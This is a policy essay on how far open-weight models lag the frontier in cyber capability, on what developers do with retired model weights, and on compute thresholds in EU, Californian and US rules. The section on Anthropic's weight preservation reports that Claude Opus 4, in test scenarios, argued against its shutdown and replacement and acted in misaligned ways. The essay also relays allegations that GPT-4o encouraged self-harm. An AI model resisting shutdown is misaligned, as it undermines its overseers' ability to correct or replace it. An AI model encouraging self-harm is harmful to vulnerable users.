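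GLM-5.3 also scored close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 and CAISI tested Mythos Preview. Z.ai scored GLM-5.2 at 24.4%, three points higher than CAISI did, so its method may produce slightly higher scores. Subtracting three points from GLM-5.3's score would leave about 51%, still much closer to Mythos Preview's 57% than to GLM-5.2's 21%.

GLM-5.3 had not caught up with the best models of August. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it slightly beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether models can trigger known flaws, but scored far lower on ExploitBench, where Mythos 5 reached 78.0%. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, with the top models already near the maximum score, so a narrow win there means little.

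### Four months or seven?

The lag between closed and open-weight models determines how long defenders have to prepare. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag with two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as cryptography or working out how an unfamiliar program operates. AISI rated 18 of them as suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it.

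AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One range requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has only a few such ranges. When a model gets stuck, it's also hard to tell whether it lacks the security skill for the next step or can't sustain a long plan. The networks had no active defenders, so even a complete success wouldn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

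Together the two tests imply a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

Other groups' estimates differ. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber ability. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general capabilities index between January and May 2026, up from the three months it reported in October 2025. In October 2026 it published a lag of six to seven months on its cyber index, which combines about 15 tests, most of them on exploits. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises this finding. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months using 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities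 are doubling every six months*.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
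| Epoch AI | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | 291 cyber tasks | Several | 5.7 months |

Epoch AI's figure for how far open models lag is larger for cyber security than for general capability. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, so the subject can't fully explain the difference between Epoch AI's two figures.

The measured gap between the two models depends heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI includes a software test that it wrote and has never published, so developers can't have trained on it. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on that test and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. The gap was much smaller on a well-known public test of software engineering, where GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Mythos Preview scored 89.6%.

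The estimated lag also depends on timing. The models that AISI and CAISI judged equal to GLM-5.2 all came out before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI made its cyber estimate after Mythos Preview, which it had placed about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A jump like that can lengthen the lag until an open model makes the same jump. The starting date can also change the measured lag. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI published its cyber estimate more than six months after the announcement.

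A lag in months also says little about how far apart the models are in ability. On Epoch AI's general index, open models trailed by eight points as well as four months, which implies that the frontier was gaining about two points a month:

lag = gap in points / frontier's gain per month = 8 / 2 = 4 months

If closed models sped up to four points a month and open models stayed eight points behind, the lag would fall to two months. Defenders would have half as long to prepare, even though open models would be no closer in ability. The shorter lag that AISI measured in 2026 may therefore partly reflect faster progress at the frontier.

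AISI avoided predicting that open models would repeat the leap Mythos Preview had made. If Anthropic's exploit test is a fair guide, GLM-5.3 repeated it within five months, near the short end of AISI's range. The longer estimates may be right for other tasks, but anyone planning a defence would be unwise to count on them.

### Old weights with new abilities

In one sense, the weights behind GLM-5.3 weren't new. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, credits every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, because both models have the same base model. These are some of the scores it gives:

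| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, flaws exploited with a two-hour limit | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 |
| ExploitGym, with a six-hour limit | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| Terminal Bench 2.1, command-line work | 81.0% | 88.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7% | 62.5% |

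The gains were very uneven. The number of flaws exploited in two hours rose 3.6-fold, while the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose by less than eight points. A regulator who tracked only academic tests would have seen modest progress and missed the most important change, the rise in exploited flaws.

Z.ai's model card describes GLM-5.3's cyber gains as emergent and faster than expected. Their speed may have been unexpected, but the gains themselves were hardly an accident, since Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview specifically on security, and its cyber abilities came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. A ban on training models to hack might have slowed Z.ai, but it wouldn't have covered Anthropic's training.

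Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June could in principle have trained it further to reach GLM-5.3's level. Few people could have done this without Z.ai's practice environments, staff and computers, but Z.ai had already paid for the expensive first stage of training.

A model can also do more with the same weights if its user lets it work for longer. Raising the ExploitGym limit from two hours to six increased GLM-5.3's successes from 105 to 130, and those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the best closed model on that test, from 216 to 293. Lyptus Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could manage tasks that take a person 3.1 hours when it was limited to two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it could use ten million.

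This matters for old models because computation keeps getting cheaper. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues estimated for hardware, then in about 4.6 years (2 × log₂ 5) a token budget five times larger will cost what the smaller one costs now. The owner of an old model would get this improvement without training anything. The improvement presumably has a limit, because some steps will be too hard for a model however long it works on them. GLM-5.2 used slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach the seventh step of AISI's simulated attack, but stalled after the eleventh.

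Open models are often cheaper to run as well. AISI found that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. One Opus run therefore cost as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs. DeepSeek's model was weaker on the simulated network, but an attacker who needs only one success among many targets may still prefer 71 attempts with it to one with Opus.

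Joshua Saxe made a related argument in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, before GLM-5.3 existed. He says that criminals gain more from a weaker model they can run privately than from a stronger one they can't get. That seems right if the weaker model is good enough for the job, and it's a reason not to judge a model's danger by its distance from the frontier.

### What defenders did with the time

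Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has argued that society should use adaptation time (AISI calls it preparation time) to get ready for a new capability, rather than hope to contain it permanently. A column in Lawfare goes further and calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It urges governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

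Project Glasswing is the best-documented attempt to use this time. Fasano and colleagues report that its members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. Mozilla's Firefox developers fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

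These numbers don't show how much of the result was due to Mythos Preview itself. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much money looking. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and better techniques for directing them. For Firefox users, it doesn't matter how a flaw was found, as long as someone fixed it before an attacker could exploit it.

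A fix protects users only after they install it. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. The blogger jyn wrote *a year to fix security* in September, after Z.ai released a cheaper version of GLM-5.3, and argued that deploying the fixes was now the hard part.

Epoch AI showed in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes into working exploits. Its researchers gave the model fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, so it didn't have to find the flaws itself. The model produced exploits for six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

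A model doesn't necessarily become less dangerous as soon as better ones overtake it. Defenders can use a stronger model to find software flaws that a weaker one would have missed. But the fix for a flaw can reveal it to attackers, so the weaker model may be more dangerous than before until users install the fix. After that, it's less dangerous to those users. Software makers can shorten the risky period by shipping fixes sooner, but how soon they ship depends on how they work rather than on which model is at the frontier.

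A simple calculation shows how the lag and the speed of repair interact. Suppose defenders know about a set of flaws from the start, and it takes them m months to protect half of the systems that are still exposed. After a head start of L months, the share still exposed is

E = 2^(−L/m)

The figures below are only illustrative, since Glasswing's members found their flaws gradually and repaired them at very different speeds.

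| Time to protect half the exposed systems | Still exposed after 4.7 months | Still exposed after 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 34% | 10% |
| 6 months | 58% | 31% |

The 4.7-month figure is roughly the time from Mythos Preview's announcement to the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and the 10-month figure is the longest lag AISI measured in 2025. The shorter head start makes little difference to fast defenders. Slow defenders would still have more than half their systems exposed when GLM-5.3's weights were released, and nearly a third after ten months.

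Repairs don't last forever either, because later updates can introduce new flaws. Better models can check new code before it ships, so the number of flaws may eventually fall permanently, but only if defenders keep using those models.

Open models can also help defenders. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Axios reports that the AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards stopped American frontier models from helping. Restricting open models would therefore take tools away from attackers but also from some defenders, especially those who would never have got into a programme like Glasswing.

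### Was Anthropic's warning exaggerated?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early October that it was. By then GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have led to more attacks, but would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

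Lambert partly revised this on 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Companies and researchers had by then disclosed a series of critical flaws in popular software, and people were talking about a "Black October". Lambert still largely stood by the original argument but was nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected an expensive and difficult change in how the industry handles software, and gave some AI safety researchers more credit for predicting a period of instability.

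Lambert also looked up what people had said in April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had warned of "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written only that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe", without saying how severe or how soon. Two months without a catastrophe count against Wiblin's warning, to the extent that GLM-5.3 is a fair substitute for Mythos Preview. They say little about Anthropic's statement, because it is so vague that almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

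The lack of known attacks is weaker evidence than Lambert first suggested. Z.ai can't see what people do with downloaded copies. Victims often don't know which tools an attacker used, and some don't disclose attacks publicly. Even before GLM-5.3 came out, researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported.

The wave of disclosures in October is also ambiguous, because disclosures can come from defenders using AI to find flaws as well as from attackers exploiting them. Lambert takes reports of overstretched incident responders as a sign that the system was working, but they could equally be a sign that it was close to its limit. His stronger point, about Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, is that a working exploit is only one step in an attack, since the attacker still has to reach a victim and profit from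 the access.

A bigger problem with using GLM-5.3 to judge what would have happened in April is that defenders had a head start by the time its weights came out. They had been using Mythos Preview for nearly five months and had fixed many of the flaws it could find. A leak in April would have given attackers the same capability before defenders had done any of that work. We would expect a quiet September whether the capability was never very dangerous or the head start had worked.

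These explanations have opposite implications for a ban, and the public evidence doesn't yet show which is right. If the capability was never very dangerous, keeping it from the public achieved little. If the head start worked, the restriction was worthwhile even though it lasted only a few months, and a ban that delayed public access by a year might have been better still. The Trump administration was already considering how to regulate open models when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

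### Harms that an update can't fix

Adaptation may work best in cyber security, because defenders can change the target. When Mozilla fixes a flaw, an exploit for it stops working on every updated copy of Firefox, no matter how many people have the exploit or how easily a model can reproduce it.

People exposed to a chemical or biological weapon can't protect themselves by installing an update. Sarin attacks the nervous system as it did when Iraq was making it in the 1980s. Iraq's stocks went bad within a year or so, but correct instructions for making sarin would be as useful now as they were then. If a model could give real help with such a weapon, that help would still be as useful after newer models could give better help.

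To defend against these weapons, governments can control the ingredients, companies can screen orders for genetic material, and hospitals can stock antidotes and vaccines. Better AI could also speed up the search for new treatments. But most treatments take years to develop and have to be physically delivered, often after people have been exposed. Many also work against only one agent or a few, and Pilz and colleagues warned that a better model may not find a cure for the rest.

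Safeguards on open models offer weak protection because anyone with the weights can remove them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that this applies to biological capabilities as much as to cyber ones. Even with its safeguards intact, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models that CAISI tested. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were accurate, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could help anyone make a weapon.

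Instructions also remove only one obstacle. Iraq had a state programme, trained chemists and a large factory, and its sarin still averaged less than 60% purity. Someone working alone would have far more trouble with materials, equipment and practical skill, and a model that only repeats textbooks wouldn't change that much. The danger comes from a model that can also solve the practical problems, and we can't predict from the lag in cyber security when open models will be able to do that.

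A regulator might reasonably lift a restriction on Mythos Preview's level of hacking ability once defenders had fixed most of what it could exploit, while continuing to check new software with better models. For a model that could really help someone make a nerve agent, a few months' head start would help defenders much less, because they would have no equivalent of the 423 Firefox bugs to fix.

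## What companies do with the weights of superseded models

Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a better model and had to decide what to do with the old weights. Developers now face this decision several times a year. Anthropic has promised to keep its old weights, OpenAI has withdrawn old models from service, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published some of its own. Unlike the Army with its leaking M55 rockets, these companies have little reason to destroy old weights.

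### Anthropic's promise to keep old weights

Anthropic has usually withdrawn its models about a year after release, according to its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*. On 4 November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) makes the same promise for any later model it uses heavily in its own work. That probably includes Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic never put it on general sale.

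Anthropic gave four reasons, including that some users prefer an old model's character even when newer models are more capable, and that researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones. Anthropic also thinks models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, though it calls this its most speculative reason.

The remaining reason for keeping old models is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, especially by a model with different values. When the scenario left it no other way to object, it engaged in what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". Anthropic hopes to make such behaviour less likely by making retirement less final. If this works, companies will have a safety argument against any law that requires them to delete old models. So far the argument rests on how models behave in fictional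 scenarios, which is weak support for keeping a model that is dangerous in other ways.

Zvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, assumes that the company was already keeping its weights and had merely made this official. The post also mentions a weakness, that the promise lasts only as long as the company. Anthropic has since said, in the constitution it wrote to describe how its Claude models should behave, that it will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if it ceases to exist. The same passage allows for deletion in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement.

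Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers and to developers who ask for it. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many users and researchers found the model especially compelling. Anthropic hasn't promised to keep other retired models available.

### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. They argued that GPT-4o's tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency made it uniquely valuable, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model*. OpenAI then brought the model back for paying subscribers. This was easy because the company still had the weights.

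In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, and the company said its newer models had the improvements GPT-4o's admirers had asked for. Based on the roughly 800 million weekly users reported for October 2025, 0.1% would be 800,000 people, though the number choosing GPT-4o each day was probably lower. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some of them tried to build their own versions.

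Others thought OpenAI had kept the model in service too long. In Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026), the group's director, Meetali Jain, blamed GPT-4o for encouraging self-harm and delusions. The group represents people suing OpenAI, and these are allegations, but they show that an old model can be dangerous for reasons that have little to do with its capabilities.

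OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but developers can still use it through the company's programming interface until 14 January 2027. On that date, customers who have trained their own versions of GPT-4o on OpenAI's platform will lose those too. Some developers may be able to keep using a model after its official shutdown by paying for dedicated machines. OpenAI defines a shutdown as the point when a model stops accepting requests through the standard interface, which doesn't mean that the company deletes the weights.

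Withdrawing a model doesn't necessarily reduce what people can do with AI. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5.5 Cyber, a preview model for security work, on 1 February 2027, and recommends that customers switch to the most capable cyber model available to them.

### xAI publishes its older models

Musk's stated policy is to publish a model once xAI has completed the next one, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source*. In practice, the releases have been less regular than that:

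| Model | Weights published | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | March 2024 | Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use |
| Grok 2.5 | August 2025 | xAI's own licence, with limits on use |
| Grok 3 | Promised for about February 2026, but still unpublished about a year after the promise | |

According to Musk, Grok 2.5, which xAI calls Grok 2, was the company's best model of 2024. xAI unveiled a better model, Grok 3, in February 2025 and released the Grok 2.5 weights six months later. Engadget's *You can now download and tweak Grok 2.5 for yourself* reports that the licence forbids people to use the model to train, create or improve other AI models. xAI apparently thought that even an outdated model could help its competitors.

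When Musk released Grok 2.5, he said Grok 3 would follow in about six months. In February 2026 he answered "Yes" when asked whether xAI would make Grok 3 openly available, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion, reports that the weights were still unreleased a year after the promise. By September, *xAI models*, an online list of the company's products, showed Grok 3 as retired. A company can therefore retire a model without publishing its weights, even after saying it would publish them.

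Publishing an old model can be good publicity. TechRadar notes that Musk used the policy to contrast xAI with OpenAI, which keeps its most powerful models closed. The *South China Morning Post* presented the release of Grok 2.5 as a challenge to China's lead in open models (Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*). By then xAI had a better model to sell, so it gave up little by publishing the old one.

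Musk's policy depends on when the next model is ready, whatever the old one can do. If Anthropic had followed it, the company would have published Mythos Preview's weights around 9 June 2026, when Mythos 5 replaced the model. Attackers would have had them 11 weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out, while defenders were still fixing the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The policy doesn't specify a delay, but the risk depends heavily on its length. With a six-month delay like the one for Grok 2.5, Anthropic would have published in December, which would have added much less risk because GLM-5.3's weights had been public since August.

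### What it costs to keep a model

Suppose a model has 743 billion parameters and each takes up one byte. The file is then about 743 GB. At an illustrative storage price of $0.02 per GB a month, keeping it costs

743 × $0.02 = $14.86 a month, or about $178 a year

One byte per parameter is realistic for some models. Grok-1, for example, has 314 billion parameters, and the files on xAI's *grok-1* download page total 318 GB. Other developers store two bytes per parameter, which would double the cost to about $30 a month. Keeping three copies of the one-byte file for a century at the same storage price would cost only about $53,500.

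It costs far more to keep a model ready for use. Grok 2.5 takes up about 500 GB and needs eight graphics processors with at least 40 GB of memory each, according to Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source*. Karpathy paid $24 an hour for an eight-chip machine when he re-created GPT-2. At that price, running one copy of Grok 2.5 all year would cost

$24 × 8,760 hours = $210,240

while storing it would cost $120. The chips in Karpathy's machine had more memory than Grok 2.5 needs, so a cheaper machine might do, but a popular model would need many machines. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of serving models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models.

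The owner can avoid most of this expense by switching the model off and reloading it when someone needs it. A commenter on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* guessed that running an old model once a month would take negligible computation, but added that the cost would be higher if the old software was difficult to install.

The cost of protecting the weights from theft is harder to estimate. A developer already has to guard its newest weights, so adding an old file to the same secure storage may cost little. Keeping a copy offline makes it harder to steal, but a thief needs only one copy, and the protection has to last as long as the model is dangerous.

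A company may lose interest in protecting a model while the model is still dangerous. If someone stole Mythos Preview in 2028, Anthropic would probably lose few customers, because it would have much better models to sell. But if a model could help someone make a nerve agent, its theft might be as dangerous years later as on the day of its release. A company that bases its security spending on commercial value would therefore protect such a model less and less, even though the public would need that protection as much as before.

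Guarding old weights becomes harder when a company fails or is taken over. Anthropic hopes to preserve its weights even if the company ceases to exist, but whoever took them over would have to pay to guard them, possibly with no income from the models. A depot full of leaking rockets obviously needs guards, but a new owner could easily neglect old weights that nobody uses.

### Would owners delete what they no longer sell?

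A company has a financial reason to keep an old model for another year if

p × B > S + G

where p is the chance that the weights turn out to be useful during the year, B is what they would then be worth, S is the cost of storage and G is the extra cost of guarding them. Suppose storage and extra security together cost $10,000 a year. Even with a 1% chance of finding a use for the model, keeping it makes sense if that use would be worth more than $1 million. A large developer might easily value an old model that highly for research, for a lawsuit or for a customer who needs the exact version.

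This inequality ran the other way for the M55. A model's owner, by contrast, can avoid most of the harm and expense just by switching the model off. Deleting the weights as well would save perhaps $178 a year in storage and remove the risk of theft. That risk is the best reason for an owner to delete old weights voluntarily, but other people would suffer much of the harm from a theft.

A law could give companies a financial reason to delete prohibited weights by fining those that keep them. The GPT-4o case suggests that companies might resist such a law less if the weights had lost their commercial value, since OpenAI cited low use when it removed the model from ChatGPT. But ending access is a much smaller step than deletion because the company can reverse it, as OpenAI did in August 2025.

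Anthropic's exception for legal requirements is more direct evidence. It suggests that the company would delete weights if the law required it, but not that it would delete an old model's weights more readily than a new one's. Most of its reasons for keeping old weights are unrelated to sales. Researchers could still be interested in a model with no customers, and if models do have morally relevant preferences, they don't lose them when a better model comes out. Anthropic might therefore object to deleting a model that it could no longer sell.

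A lawsuit filed on 1 July 2026 shows how an order to delete an old model could also affect newer ones. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a man who blames GPT-4o for worsening his delusions and encouraging a suicide attempt. Among other measures, the complaint seeks the deletion of models built from conversations with him and other vulnerable users, if OpenAI obtained those conversations without proper safeguards. If OpenAI had used them to train its current models, the demand would cover those models too. The deletion request doesn't appear in the complaint's final list of remedies, though the list leaves room for other relief. The complaint is only one side's request, so it doesn't show what a court would order or how OpenAI would respond.

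Newer models can also depend on old ones more directly. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so Z.ai could delete the finished weights of GLM-5.2 without losing much. It would lose more by deleting the base model, because it might want to train another version from it. But if the base model survived, Z.ai could repeat the post-training and recover much of what it had deleted. An effective deletion rule would have to cover the base model, which may still be commercially valuable long after the product built on it is obsolete.

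A company may be more willing to delete an old model once it has little commercial value, but it is also more willing to publish it. Voluntary deletion brings very little of the goodwill that publication does. Once other people have downloaded the weights, deleting the company's own copy achieves little. Lawmakers who wanted to use obsolescence to make deletion easier would therefore have to restrict publication while the model was still new and its owner had commercial reasons to keep it private.

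## Legal thresholds: fixed numbers and a US rule that followed open models

The owner of an old model can keep it, delete it or publish it unless a law restricts that choice. Laws that single out powerful models mostly use a compute threshold. The amount of computation used to train a finished model is fixed, so the model doesn't fall below the threshold when better ones appear. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would instead have stopped controlling a closed model once somebody published an equally good open-weight model.

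### Fixed numbers in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26. Both laws impose duties above their thresholds, but neither bans the models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
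| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Main duties | Test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
| Who can change the number | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | The state legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

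The European threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model doesn't, despite its size, and the Commission can impose the duties on a smaller model that it judges equally capable. Publishing the weights doesn't free a developer from these duties.

The amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would not change the threshold. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to make its first recommendations on whether to update the state law's definitions.

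### Why one number drifts in two directions

As developers train larger models, a fixed compute threshold that once covered only frontier models eventually covers models well behind the frontier. GPT-4 was the first model known to pass 10^25 FLOP, in March 2023, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above that level.

Meanwhile, better training methods bring old capabilities under the line. Suppose a model took 10^26 FLOP to train, and the computation needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, the slowest rate in the range that Barnett cites. A new model could match it with only 10^25 FLOP after t years, where

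10^26 / 3^t = 10^25, so t = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1

After a little over two years, a developer could reproduce the capability without crossing even the European threshold. At the fastest rate in Barnett's range, sixtyfold a year, that would be possible in less than seven months.

No single change to the threshold can correct both drifts. Raising it spares developers whose models have become ordinary but lets more dangerous capabilities through. Lowering it keeps a given capability covered but requires regulators to supervise more and more small developers. A regulator who wants to watch the frontier should therefore raise the threshold over time, and one who wants to control a particular capability should lower it.

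The AI Act gives the Commission reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. The Commission must take account of "algorithmic improvements", which by themselves are a reason to lower the number. But the updated threshold is also supposed to reflect the "state of the art", and the Act defines the capabilities it covers as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Europe's fixed number is therefore a proxy for a partly relative standard. If the Commission raised the number to keep up with the frontier, the developer of an older model could be freed from its duties even though the model was no safer than before.

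### What the AI Diffusion Rule controlled

The US rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It restricted exports of advanced chips and created a new export category, 4E091, for model weights. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, its controls on weights would have been the first.

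Under 4E091, a company needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model abroad if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. The bureau would refuse licences for most destinations by default. Companies based in 18 places it trusted, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions. The rule also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to American export law.

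People overseas could still use a controlled model through a website or programming interface. The bureau was worried about the model file, because a terrorist organisation that obtained it could keep the model's full capabilities permanently. The bureau also thought a single leak would be hard to contain.

The bureau treated training computation as a reasonable proxy for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It admitted that models below 10^26 had shown "concerning capabilities", but thought controls on them would be ineffective because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers had their own models. The availability of existing models therefore influenced even the fixed part of the threshold. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) adds that the bureau didn't believe any existing model met the criteria.

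### Why published weights were exempt

The rule didn't apply to published weights. A developer could publish a model's weights online without a licence, but would have needed one to send the same weights, unpublished, to a company in Brazil. The White House promised in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the rule would not "in any way inhibit" the publication of open weights. The security guidelines for approved data centres also had an exception for intentional publication, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text.

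The bureau gave several reasons. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for now. For example, small research groups could study the safety of open models, and small companies had used them to build some of the best translation software. The bureau said the government would keep watching for greater risks.

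A second exemption covered closed models that were no better than what anyone could download. The rule did not control a model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model, as measured by a combination of widely used benchmarks. The US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy would make the comparison. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the result as a scale that could "float upwards" as developers published better models:

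T = max(10^26, N)

T is the threshold for control, and N is the number of operations needed to match the best open-weight model. As long as N stayed below 10^26, the second exemption made no difference. It would matter only once open models became much stronger. The bureau thought open weights were safe mainly because they were weaker than closed ones, and by then that might no longer be true.

### What happens when an open model overtakes a closed one

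Suppose a company trains a closed model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and the model can give real help to someone making a nerve agent. The company needs a licence to export the weights. Eight months later another developer publishes the weights of a better model, and the government estimates that matching it would take 2 × 10^26 operations. The threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 and the control on the first model lapses, although that model can still help just as much with nerve agents.

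The bureau reasoned that the control no longer achieved anything, because anyone who wanted such a model for a harmful purpose could download the open one and would have "no incentive to divert" the closed one. This makes sense as long as the open model is a substitute.

General benchmarks are a poor way to check that. The open model might be better at mathematics and programming but worse at chemistry, and then lifting the control would give weapon makers something new. Epoch AI's estimates suggest how this could happen in cyber security, where open models lagged further behind closed ones than on its general index. If both lags applied to the same closed model, the rule would have lifted the control on it two or three months before any open model matched it at hacking.

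The rule also compared amounts of computation rather than the two models' scores. A company with unusually efficient methods might surpass the best open model using fewer operations than the government thought necessary to match it. Its model would then be exempt even though nobody could download anything as good. Conversely, as methods improve, matching the same open model takes less computation, so the threshold N can fall. If the government kept its estimate up to date, it might have to control an old closed model again while everyone could still download its equal.

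According to the bureau, people who retrained an open-weight model and kept the result private stayed outside the rule if the extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of N, whichever was higher. WilmerHale's summary gives lower limits, 10^25 operations or 10%. Under the 25% limit, once N reached 4 × 10^26, a company could add 10^26 operations of private training, as much as the rule's original threshold, and export the result freely. Post-training alone made GLM-5.3 far better at hacking than GLM-5.2, so an allowance meant for harmless adjustments could let through a very different model.

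The European Commission had to draw a similar line in its July 2025 guidelines, which suggest that someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the extra training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

### A limit that rises on a timetable

The Diffusion Rule's chip controls handled obsolescence differently, with a limit that rose over time. They limited how much computing power approved data-centre companies from outside the trusted countries could install in each country. The limit started at 633 million units of processing performance in early 2025 and was to reach 5,064 million in 2027, an eightfold increase. The bureau chose these figures to keep the companies about 12 months behind the computing power needed for the most advanced models.

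A timetable is easier to plan around than a threshold that moves whenever somebody publishes a model, and rival developers can't change the timetable. But the regulator has to guess years ahead how fast frontier models will grow. The bureau set limits only up to 2027 and planned to review the limits for later years annually.

### Why the Trump administration dropped the rule

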